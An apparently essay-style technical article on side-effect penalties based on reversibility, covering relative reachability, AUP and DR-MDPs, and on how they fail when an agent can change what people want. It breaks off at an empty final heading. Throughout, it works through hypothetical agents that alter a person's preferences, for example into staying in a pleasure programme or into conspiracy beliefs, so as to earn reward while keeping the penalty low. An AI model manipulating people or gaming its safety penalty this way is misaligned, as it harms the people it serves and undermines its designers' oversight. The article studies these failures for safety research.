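# Side-effect penalties based on reversibility, and agents that change what people want

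## Side-effect penalties and the ability to go back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward set by its designer. A side-effect penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from this reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than the task needs. Several well-known penalties measure the change by what remains possible afterwards. The agent loses a lot of reward if its actions make it impossible to return to an earlier state, and little or nothing otherwise.

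This is a reasonable way to protect furniture, but it has a problem when an agent can change what people want. Suppose an assistant has the task of keeping someone in good spirits. It moves the person into a pleasure programme, which supplies pleasant experiences all day, and changes their wishes so that they want to stay. The person is free to leave, and the assistant could take them home tomorrow and change their wishes back. The person won't ask for that, but a penalty of this kind would still be lower because the assistant could do it.

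### States, actions and what the reward leaves out

Most work on side effects models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write it as a tuple (S, A, r, p, γ) in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. S is the set of states, where a state is everything the model records about the world at one moment, and A is the set of actions. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s, a) gives the numerical reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. So any fact about a person that affects what happens next, such as what they want, has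 to be part of the state, or the model will get the person's behaviour wrong.

A policy sets the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a no-op, an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Side effects come from what the reward function omits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If the quickest way is to knock over a vase of water in its path, the robot will probably do so, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. An optimiser that is indifferent to the vase will sacrifice it for any gain, however small. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but that penalty doesn't cover the electrical sockets,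 the walls, or anything else the designer did not think of.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments in which the agent receives one reward function and the experimenters score it on a second, hidden one that also covers safety. In one environment, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, so the best policy under the reward it receives is to take the short route, which pushes the box into a corner it can't be moved out of. The hidden function subtracts 10 for this. The longer route leaves the box where the agent can push it back.

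Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the designer's intended reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment regardless of the task. The second part is much harder to write because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. But people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a general penalty for large changes is a rough substitute for this part.

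### Why a penalty and not a constraint

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each step, the total reward

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, which the designer compares with the result of the agent's action. It might be the starting state or the state that a no-op would have produced. The measure d gives the actual state's deviation from the baseline, and β sets the weight of that deviation relative to the task. Choices of d include relative reachability, which averages the loss of access across all states, and attainable utility preservation, which tracks changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals.

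The paper illustrates the form with two tasks. In one, the agent must get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but the designer wants the agent to spare the vase and break the eggs. To see how β achieves this, suppose, with invented numbers, that the detour round the vase reduces reward by 2, the omelette earns 50, and d equals 1 for either breakage. Then any β between 2 and 50 makes the agent walk round the vase and cook the omelette. A constraint that the starting state must always remain reachable would rule out the omelette, however large its reward. Constraints suit a designer who knows exactly what the agent must never do, but side effects are difficult because the designer doesn't know this.

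Penalising deviation is closely related to constraining it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight on a penalty can act as a Lagrange multiplier, meaning that a given weight corresponds to an implied limit on deviation at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. The designer can adjust the weight, but setting it well is difficult because the range of useful weights can be very narrow. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

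If the deviation measure d counts the wrong thing, changing its weight β does not fix it. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce a lot of harmless waste and others a little toxic waste, and the controller prefers the toxic kind at every weight low enough for the plant to run at all. The problem is starker with an agent that changes what people want, because if d is zero for that change, the penalty is zero whatever the value of β.

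### Keeping the starting state within reach

Judging an action by whether the agent can get back from it predates side-effect penalties and comes from robotics. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) started from an assumption common in learning algorithms, that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The assumption fails for real machines because they can break. Similarly, a skier who explores a valley with no lift learns about the valley but can't get back out.

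Their remedy is to constrain how the agent explores. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring it to its home state s₀ with probability at least δ. The same return policy must be used in every world the agent considers possible. In one of their counter-examples, the way home runs through one exit in half the possible worlds and through another exit in the rest. A way home exists in every world, but the agent would not know which exit to take, so they class the exploration as unsafe.

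Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general (no known method solves every case efficiently), so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that a computer can check. They tested it on a simulated rover crossing real Martian terrain, which could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With δ at 0.98 it learned more than twice as much about the map, by their measure, and with δ at 0.70 about eleven times as much. Caution helped the rover explore because it protected the rover's own freedom to move. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept the same requirement with less computation.

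*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that earns reward for restoring the starting conditions. Before the forward policy takes an action, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. With a reset reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimate is the probability of getting back. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that needed outside help by 78%, without increasing the number of steps the agent took to solve the task.

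Eysenbach and colleagues base their method on the intuition that reversible sequences of actions are safe because the agent can always undo them. This is close to true for a robot arm pushing a puck around a table, since the puck has no wishes that the arm could change in the process.

Krakovna and colleagues raise two other objections to the starting-state criterion. It penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. It also gives the agent a reason to interfere when the world changes by itself, for instance by stopping a person from eating their lunch. These objections shaped later measures and baselines, but the underlying idea is still in use. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is a learned estimate of how reversible an action is. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests a learned recovery policy on a simulated point mass that has to steer past a trap.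 At one setting of the hazard, the policy reduced the capture rate from 0.63 to zero and raised the success rate from 0.25 to 0.50, but it sometimes failed with larger traps. For language-model agents that operate software tools, *POLAR* (2026) gives a call full weight if another call inverts it, reduced weight if another call only compensates for it, and zero weight if it permanently uses something up.

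### The four-state case

A very small MDP can describe the pleasure programme in these terms. The person is either in their old life (O) or in the programme (P), and wants one or the other. The first letter of a state is where the person is and the second is what they want, so in PO the person is in the programme and wants their old life back.

In each step, the agent can move the person, change what the person wants, or wait (the no-op). The person does nothing while the agent acts. Once the agent is idle, the person moves in one step to whatever they want. Every transition is deterministic.

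| State | Where the person is | What they want | If the agent moves them | If the agent changes the wish | If the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OO | old life | old life | PO | OP | OO |
| PO | programme | old life | OO | PP | OO |
| PP | programme | programme | OP | PO | PP |
| OP | old life | programme | PP | OO | PP |

The agent's moves form a square. Neighbouring corners differ in one letter and are one step apart. The opposite corners, OO and PP, are two steps apart in either direction.

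The assistant takes the path from OO through PO to PP. The last column shows why it would take the second step. If it only moves the person, they leave the first time it pauses, but if it also changes the wish, they stay for good without further effort from the assistant. Any task reward for time spent in the programme therefore also rewards changing the wish. The assistant could instead take an equally long route through OP, changing the wish first and then waiting for the person to enter the programme unaided, so that it never moves them itself.

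The case favors the agent in one respect by assuming that the agent can change a wish back as easily as it first changed it, which may not be true of real preferences. Without this assumption, no path would lead from PP to OO, and a penalty on irreversible change would register the loss in the ordinary way. With it, the agent can undo everything it does, and only the person's wish keeps them where they are.

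### Being able to return and wanting to

There is a capacity to return if some available course of action leads back to the earlier state. PP has this capacity because the agent can change the wish and then either move the person or wait for them to leave, which brings the state back to OO after two steps. There is a willingness to return if the person, as they now are, would choose to go back. This can be tested in the four-state case by leaving the agent idle. The person gets home from PO in one step but never leaves from PP, even though the same door is available to them.

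John Locke made a similar distinction between being able to leave and being willing to in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, first published in 1690. A prisoner whose chains are off and whose door is open is "perfectly at liberty", even if he stays because of the dark, the weather or having nowhere else to lodge. In another example from the same chapter, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see and locks them in. The man wakes delighted and stays willingly, but he is not free to go, and he has not noticed because he has no wish to leave.

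On Locke's account, the person in PP is at liberty, and a penalty that checks only for this kind of liberty is defensible. People who move to a new city often come to like it, and a designer who treated every contented stay as damage would penalize the agent for ordinary success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* contrasts this view, that liberty depends on how many doors are open, with the view that it depends on whether people go through the right doors for the right reasons. Reachability penalties fit the first view, except that they count the doors open to the agent rather than to the person.

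A stricter account of the capacity to reverse a change does not alter this. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify AI agents' tool calls by how far they can be reversed. Exact restoration requires that a full record of the prior state exists, that some party already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. These requirements suit a file system. But an assistant that kept a perfect record of a person's old wishes, and had the means to reinstate them, could meet the first two and still never be asked to restore those wishes.

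PP differs from Locke's open prison in where the preference came from. Bad weather keeps the prisoner indoors, and nobody arranged the weather to keep him there. In PP the agent produced the wish to stay, and it could have produced the same wish for any other destination, so the person's contentment is poor evidence that the move was good. Amodei and colleagues remark in passing that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it". That is sound advice about vases, since breaking one doesn't change whether people like the result. In the four-state case the liking is itself a side effect, so PP would pass the test whatever the programme contained.

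## Deciding what the model records about the person

A side-effect penalty compares states, so a difference affects it only if the evaluator included that difference in the states. Before choosing a penalty, an evaluator scoring the pleasure programme therefore has to decide how the model will represent what the person wants. The evaluator can leave preferences out of the state, include them as one feature among others (as the four-state case does), or treat them as a reward function that can change.

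### Leaving preferences out

If the model records only where the person is, OO and OP become one state, O, and PO and PP become another, P. A person in the programme who wants to leave is then recorded the same way as one who wants to stay, so both get the same score whatever baseline and deviation measure the designer picks. The agent may be penalised for moving the person, but it gets no extra penalty for changing what they want.

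The assistant does even better on the route through OP, because changing the wish first leaves the model in O. The model records that the agent took one action that had no effect, then did nothing while the person moved of their own accord. A designer who compares each step with the result of a no-op finds no difference at either step.

The omission also breaks the Markov assumption. Suppose the person wanted to stay in three out of four idle steps in the agent's training data. The agent would estimate that someone in P has a one in four chance of leaving. This estimate is wrong for everyone, since a person in PO always leaves and a person in PP never does. An engineer who saw the estimate fall month after month would have good reason to suspect that the state is missing something.

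Designers have understandable reasons for leaving people's preferences out of the model. Sensors detect where people are but not what they want, and the omission does no harm in a test environment full of boxes and vases.

### Including the wish as a feature

With the second letter restored, changing the person's wish takes the model from PO to PP, so a deviation measure at least has two different states to compare. But "wants the programme" is a fact of the same kind as "the vase is on the left", and recording it doesn't give the person any say in how the agent scores the result.

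The evaluator also chose to record what the person wants with a single letter, and could have added how strongly they want their old life, why they want it, or whether they are glad to want it. Suppose the agent takes someone into the programme and later restores both letters, but they now want their old life only out of habit, where before they loved it. In the four-state model this person is back in OO, so the agent counts as having undone everything. A model that also recorded their reasons would show a loss. Whether two states count as the same therefore depends on which differences the evaluator thought worth recording.

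### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that this problem arises even when nobody's preferences change. In its example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts stands at the edge. The fastest way across is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool. The question is whether the robot can undo that.

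If people care only about roughly how much water is in the bucket, the robot can refill it from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, undoing the kick takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about the particular molecules, the kick can't be undone. Armstrong imagines three buckets that might look identical to the robot. One holds ordinary water, one holds water carefully balanced for an industrial process, and one holds the water from a beloved husband's last bath before he died.

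Strictly speaking, almost every action is irreversible. When people call a change reversible, they mean that they can get back to a state similar enough that they don't care about the difference. So Armstrong concludes that any measure of irreversible or low impact has to include some portion of human preferences. He also rejects having the robot walk round the bucket every time as a precaution. Almost anything the robot might do causes a large loss under some possible utility function, so a robot that avoided all such losses would never move.

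Alex Turner, one of the designers of attainable utility preservation (AUP), replied below the post that this was "the wrong framing". He wrote that AUP is meant to stop the agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, not to work out what it would mean for people to be minimally affected, and that it has little to do with literal reversibility. He thought the robot in this example would probably walk round the bucket, because kicking it disturbs the robot's ability to pursue most goals, and he saw no real risk in that. Armstrong answered that the robot must sometimes kick the bucket, and that only human preferences distinguish those times from the others.

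Victoria Krakovna, who was lead author on the relative reachability paper, thought the molecules were a distraction and restated the objection as a dilemma. If the designer uses information about human preferences to choose AUP's auxiliary goals, Armstrong has no objection, but if the designer doesn't, the robot may receive the same penalty for the worthless bucket as for the precious one. Turner called this a cogent summary but maintained that there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure needs to do.

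I think the best attempt to escape the dilemma came from another commenter, Michael Cohen. He argued that for most goals the particular atoms don't matter, so kicking over the bucket sets an agent back by roughly the effort of mixing the water again. If AUP works as intuition suggests (he was unsure that it does), a mixture that is hard to remake gets more protection than one that is easy to remake, without anyone consulting human preferences. This handles the industrial bucket rather well, but it doesn't protect the bathwater, which is useless for almost every purpose and matters to one person.

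Krakovna's solution was to give up strict neutrality. If there is a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can lower the weight on the whole penalty so that the robot runs through. If the water is precious, the designer can put extra weight on the states or goals that involve it, perhaps by inferring from the starting state what people have made an effort to preserve. She asked only that an impact measure require less information about preferences than fully learning human values would. Armstrong agreed, and added that people with very different values can often agree on what counts as low impact. Two years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

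Armstrong's examples hold people's preferences fixed. Suppose the robot belongs to the widow and spends a few weeks persuading her that it is foolish to be sentimental about water. Then it kicks the bucket over and refills it from the pool. By the everyday standard of reversibility, the robot has undone the change, because she no longer cares about the difference. If it had done the same thing a month earlier, it would have destroyed something irreplaceable.

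So the standard has to specify a time as well as a person. Weights inferred from the starting state do this, since they reflect what she cared about before the robot began its work, and the robot gains nothing by changing what she cares about. But if she comes to terms with her husband's death on her own and decides to water the garden from the bucket, the robot will keep treating the water as precious until somebody updates the weights. Updating them is safe only if the robot had no part in her change of mind.

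### Why designers wanted a penalty that ignores preferences

A penalty is value-agnostic if the designer can compute it without information about what people value. Turner once listed this among the properties an impact measure should have, though he later stopped grading measures that way. There were sensible reasons for the requirement, even if the example of the widow's bucket may make it look perverse.

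Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, lists reliably specifying human preferences as one of the field's major challenges. A side-effect penalty is most useful when that specification has gone wrong, but if the designer builds the penalty from the same learned model of human preferences as the reward, one error can corrupt both. The approach is also circular, because a penalty that reliably covered every bad change would have to include most of what people value, and a designer who had that could tell the agent to avoid bad changes without a separate penalty.

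Another reason to measure the person's options, and I think the best one, is that some agents can change what people want. If the penalty depends on what the person currently minds losing, such an agent can lower it by teaching them to mind less. It can't lower a penalty based on options this way, as long as the count of options doesn't depend on what the person wants.

This argument predates machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the terms "negative liberty" and "positive liberty" to an essay Isaiah Berlin first published in 1958. In that essay, Berlin defined liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants, a definition he later withdrew. Under that definition, a slave could become free by learning to be content, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them not to want anything he didn't intend to grant. Berlin concluded that liberty must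 depend on which options are open to a person, including options the person doesn't want.

Philip Pettit accepted this in a 2011 article on Berlin and argued that it commits Berlin to more. If people can't make themselves free by adapting to a locked door, Pettit reasoned, they can't do it by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving it unlocked either. He concluded that a person is free only if nobody has the power to close the door at will. This is relevant to the four-state case, where the only way back from PP depends on the agent.

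Berlin's argument is a reason not to use the person's current wishes as the standard, but it is not a reason to leave them out of the state. The two are easy to confuse because "ignoring preferences" describes both. A designer can record, as a fact about the world, that the person now wants the programme and still compute the penalty without considering whether anyone approves. The four-state case does this, so it can be used to test value-agnostic penalties, but it can't represent anyone's opinion of the result.

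### Preferences as a changing reward function

To include those opinions, the evaluator can use a model that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). They define it as a tuple

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before, except that S now covers only the world outside the person's head. Θ is the set of preference states the person might be in, and θ is one of them. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next preference state, so an action can change either or both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which evaluates every possible step, including steps that happen when the person has some other θ. Someone who has never entered the programme can therefore have a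 view about being in it and liking it.

Carroll and colleagues use θ for anything in the person that affects how they evaluate a step, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available method for learning a person's preferences would produce at that moment. The evaluator still has to decide what belongs in θ. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one. It would be odd to call that a change of values, but a learning method may not be able to distinguish it from one.

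Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function all along, with apparent changes being only different distorted readings of it. Even if such a function exists, they argue, recovering it would take either a correct model of every human bias or a person who is fully informed and free of bias, and neither seems obtainable. Either way, the evaluator would face what look like changing preferences.

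Their main example concerns Bob, who might become a conspiracy theorist. There is one external state, so only his preferences can change. At each step the AI system either shows Bob conspiracy content, which puts him in θ_influenced for the next step, or does nothing, which puts him in θ_natural. The influence lapses unless the system renews it. In the four-state case, by contrast, a changed wish stays changed until the agent changes it back. This difference matters when a penalty has to handle influence that the agent keeps renewing.

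In his natural state, Bob gives 10 to a step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to one in which it influences him. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being influenced. These are the totals over three steps, starting with Bob in his natural state.

| What the system does | Natural Bob judges every step | Influenced Bob judges every step | Bob judges each step as he is when it begins |
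|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone each time | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Influences him each time | −300 | 300 | 100 |

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected sum of R_θ over all the steps, with θ held fixed. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the natural Bob wants the system never to influence him, while the influenced Bob wants it always to. Preferences can change without creating ambiguity. If the influenced Bob also preferred to be left alone, doing nothing would be optimal under both reward functions.

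The pleasure programme example gives the same result. Suppose each version of the person gives 1 to every step that ends where they want to be and 0 to every other step. Starting in OO, an assistant that waits for three steps scores 3 by the preferences of the person who wants their old life and 0 by those of the person who wants the programme. An assistant that moves the person, changes their wish and then waits scores 0 and 3 respectively, so the sequence that looks like manipulation is what the person who wants the programme would have asked for.

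### Which preferences should judge

If θ is part of the state, as in the second modelling option, and one reward function depends on the whole state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with an ordinary best policy. This can seem to solve the problem already. Carroll and colleagues find two ways to interpret this formulation.

On the more natural reading, the reward for each step comes from the preferences the person has when the step begins, as in the last column of the table. If the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it loses 100 on the first step, while he still objects, and gains 100 on each later step. Over two steps this totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but over three or more steps influencing him always scores higher. The natural Bob's objection counts only on the first step, because the system has then turned him into someone who doesn't object. Nobody stated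 or argued for this rule, which came with the decision to treat θ as part of the state.

On the other reading, the larger state doesn't determine which θ should evaluate each step, so the designer still has to choose a rule. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate rules, which differ mainly in whose preferences count and when.

They also prove that, once the designer has chosen a rule, any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP, though the state may have to include the whole history. So the third option can't express anything that an ordinary MDP can't. Its advantage is that the designer has to state whose preferences are used for evaluation. With an ordinary reward function, that choice may be made without anyone noticing.

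A designer also can't tell from the model alone which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is too tired to want it. Many people would side with the influenced Diana but with the natural Bob, although Carroll and colleagues allow that the trainer may be paternalistic. No rule that uses only the mathematics can do both, because the numbers and transitions are the same in the two cases.

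The four-state case has a double of this kind. Suppose O is a life of addiction and P is a clinic, and the assistant brings someone in against their wishes and then helps them want recovery. Every state, transition and reward is the same as in the pleasure programme, so any penalty computed from those alone gives the clinic and the programme the same score. An evaluator who thinks the scores should differ has to add information about how the agent changed the person's wish, or about which wish should count.

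## Scoring a change of preferences with reachability penalties

Once the state includes the person's preferences, an evaluator can compute a penalty for changing them. Reachability penalties are a good place to start because the four-state case takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### From reachability to a penalty

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

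R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N]

Here N is the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from x to y, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γᵣ is at most 1 and is separate from the one applied to rewards. max_π means the formula uses the policy that gives the highest value. If the best policy always reaches y in three steps, R is γᵣ³. R is 0 if no policy ever reaches y, and 1 if x and y are the same state.

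When γᵣ equals 1, reachability is undiscounted, so R is the probability that the best policy ever reaches y, and only irreversible changes can lower it. When γᵣ is below 1, a slow return also lowers R, so the penalty applies to reversible changes too.

The simplest penalty built on this is the unreachability of the baseline state s′ from the current state s:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Relative reachability (RR) covers every state x in the model, not only the baseline:

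d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state, the formula takes the reachability the agent would have had from the baseline and subtracts the reachability it has now. It replaces gains with zero and averages the results over all |S| states. An agent that makes one state unreachable therefore can't offset the penalty by making another reachable.

Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability and relative reachability on the Box environment, where the shortest route to the goal jams a box into a corner. They rescaled the hidden score so that 1 stood for the longer, safe route and 0 for the shortcut. With every baseline they tried, unreachability scored 0, the same as no penalty, while relative reachability scored close to 1.

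Unreachability fails here because it can penalize a small irreversible change as much as a large one, which Krakovna and colleagues call magnitude insensitivity. On the safe route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum of 1 on both routes, which gives the agent no reason to avoid the short one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, because a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else.

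For each penalty, the researchers tried weights β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. This made the test generous, since a designer outside the laboratory couldn't choose the weight that way. Unreachability still failed, so the problem was the measure itself rather than the choice of weight.

### The four-state case

In the four-state case, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most two steps. Undiscounted reachability is therefore 1 for every pair of states, and every difference in the RR formula is 0. This means the RR penalty is 0 for taking the person from OO to PP, where they are in the programme and want to stay. Undiscounted unreachability is also 0.

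The agent incurs a penalty when reachability is discounted. With a discount factor γᵣ of 0.9, a state one step away has reachability 0.9 and a state two steps away has 0.81. The last column of the table gives relative reachability with OO as the baseline.

| Current state | Reachability of OO | Reachability of PO | Reachability of PP | Reachability of OP | RR penalty against OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
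| OO | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| PO | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.0475 |
| OP | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0475 |
| PP | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.0475 |

Moving the person leads to PO. OO is now one step away instead of zero, a loss of 0.10, and OP is two steps away instead of one, a loss of 0.09. The total of 0.19, divided by four states, gives a penalty of 0.0475. Changing the person's wish leads to OP. The same calculation applies with PO in place of OP, so this measure gives changing the wish the same penalty as moving the person.

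The penalty for PP is also 0.0475, even though the agent has both moved the person and changed their wish, which might be expected to roughly double it. PO and OP are each one step from PP, just as they were from OO, so the only reachability lost is that of OO. That loss is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and dividing it by the four states gives 0.0475. The three penalties are equal at any discount, because each equals (1 − γᵣ²)/4. At γᵣ = 0.99, the value that Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, each is about 0.005.

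Suppose the assistant earns 1 for every step that ends with the person in the programme, and OO remains the baseline throughout. If it changes the wish, it nets 1 − 0.0475β on every step. If it only moves the person, it nets the same amount on every second step, because the person leaves in between. The assistant therefore changes the wish when β is below about 21 and leaves the person alone when β is above that, so no value of β makes it move the person into the programme without also changing the wish.

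### When the agent can't restore the wish

Now suppose the agent can make the person want the programme but can't make them want their old life again. From PP it can still reach OP by moving the person home, but it can no longer reach OO or PO. It has lost access to two of the four states, so the undiscounted RR penalty for PP against OO rises from 0 to 0.5.

With γᵣ at 0.9, the penalty for PP is 0.475, while the penalty for moving the person without changing their wish is still 0.0475. Over a long run, any β between roughly 1.1 and 21 now makes the assistant take the person into the programme, let them leave, and never change what they want. This behaviour is sensible, or at least much more sensible than before, and the penalty produces it without any information about whether the programme is good for people.

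Reachability penalties can therefore account for changes in preferences. If the state includes a person's wish and the agent can't restore it once it is lost, relative reachability penalizes the loss as it would the loss of any other irreplaceable thing in the model, based on the share of states that the agent can no longer reach.

The penalty for changing a person's preferences depends on how many possible wishes the evaluator has listed. Suppose the model includes ten wishes instead of two, and the agent can still produce all of them except the wish for the old life. The undiscounted penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because it is averaged over more wishes, even though the person has lost the same thing.

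### Why a more skilful agent pays less

Some agents can restore the person's old wish only some of the time, which puts them between agents with full control over the person's wishes and agents that cannot restore it at all. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt leaves the current wish unchanged. The penalties for PP against OO are then as follows.

| Chance that one attempt restores the old wish | Undiscounted RR | RR with γᵣ = 0.9 |
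|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 |

The undiscounted penalty disappears as soon as there is any chance of success, because an agent that can keep trying will succeed eventually. The discounted penalty falls more gradually, but it is only a tenth as large for an agent that always succeeds as for one that cannot reverse the change. In every row, the person is in the programme, wants to stay, and will stay. The rows differ only in how well the agent could manipulate the person if it tried.

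An agent gets a lower score if it is good at restoring people's wishes, not if it is merely good at changing them. In principle it could have one skill without the other, but an agent persuasive enough to talk someone into a pleasure programme may well be able to talk them out of it.

Practice, like skill, can lower the penalty. The agents in the 2018 experiments had to estimate reachabilities. Krakovna and colleagues initially set every reachability between different states to 0, and raised the estimates as the agent observed transitions. An assistant that has tried everything in the four-state case except changing a wish back would estimate that PP is a trap, and the undiscounted penalty would be 0.5. If it then changes one person's wish back, the update links PP to PO, and through PO to OO. The penalty drops to 0 for everyone the assistant puts in the programme afterwards, even if it never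 changes a wish back again.

The cause is the term max_π in the definition of reachability, which makes R(PP; OO) the highest value that any policy open to the agent can give. One policy changes the person's wish and then waits for them to go home, which takes two steps and gives 0.81. Another leaves the person alone, and they never go home, which gives 0. The maximum is therefore 0.81. The person's refusal to leave has no effect on it, because the best policy begins by overriding that refusal. The maximum also stays the same if the assistant is rewarded for time in the programme and so has every reason to avoid this policy.

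*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a good argument for taking the maximum. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. If the agent breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The paper's method draws a future task at random, where each task is to reach one particular state, and rewards the agent for how well it could do that task. The agent gets the reward only if both it and an imaginary reference agent that started from the baseline reach the goal. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the four-state case, the average future-task value is 0.9025 if the agent leaves the person in OO and 0.855 if it leaves them in any of the other three states. The difference is 0.0475,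 the same as before.

Assuming the best policy makes sense here, since an agent that receives a new task will presumably try to do it well. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes a similar hope, that keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be easier than making sure it learns that goal. But somebody has to ask for the new task. Drawing tasks at random gives "take this person back to OO" a probability of one in four. Once the person is in PP, the assistant can still do this task, but the person won't ask for it because the assistant has removed their reason to. If it treats everyone this way, there may be nobody left who would ask.

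Discounted reachability includes the time a return takes but not the rewards the agent loses on the way. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also propose adding a term for these lost rewards. If the reward function gave the agent a large negative reward for overriding someone's wishes, the agent would lose more reward in returning from PP, and the penalty for PP would rise. But a designer who could specify that negative reward could apply it directly when the assistant first changes the wish, without using reachability.

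### Putting weights on states

People care much more about keeping access to some states than to others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest giving each state x a weight wₓ in the relative reachability sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. In the four-state case, an obvious choice is a large weight on OO, the life the person had and wanted before the assistant arrived.

Without discounting, the weighted penalty is zero for any set of weights, because every term in the sum is wₓ × 0.

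Weights do help when the agent can't restore the old wish. If weights that add up to 1 replace the factor of 1/4, the undiscounted penalty for PP is w_OO + w_PO, which an evaluator can set as close to 1 as they like. Weighting also fixes the model with ten wishes, where a plain average makes the loss look small.

The discounted case with full control falls in between. The penalties against OO become:

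- 0.10 w_OO + 0.09 w_OP for moving the person (PO);
- 0.10 w_OO + 0.09 w_PO for changing their wish (OP);
- 0.19 w_OO for doing both (PP).

For the first action from OO, changing the wish incurs a larger penalty than moving the person only if w_PO is larger than w_OP. The evaluator would have to value being able to put someone in the programme against their will more than being able to leave them at home wishing they were in it. It is hard to think of a reason for this except that it gives the desired answer.

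Putting all the weight on OO works better. The penalty is then 0.10 for moving the person and 0.19 for PP. If the assistant receives a reward of 1 per step in the programme, a β between about 3.6 and 10 now stops it from changing the wish. But the penalty is 0.09 higher in PP than in PO only because returning to OO takes two steps instead of one. If an assistant learned to restore the wish and bring the person home in a single step, the penalty would be 0.10 in both states. The weighting would then add no penalty for changing the wish, and the assistant would go back to changing it.

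An evaluator who learns the weights from feedback also has to decide when to ask for it. A person asked while in PP might well put all the weight on PP. The assistant has made PP easier to reach, and the measure counts gains in reachability as zero, so there would be no penalty.

### Reachability beyond small gridworlds

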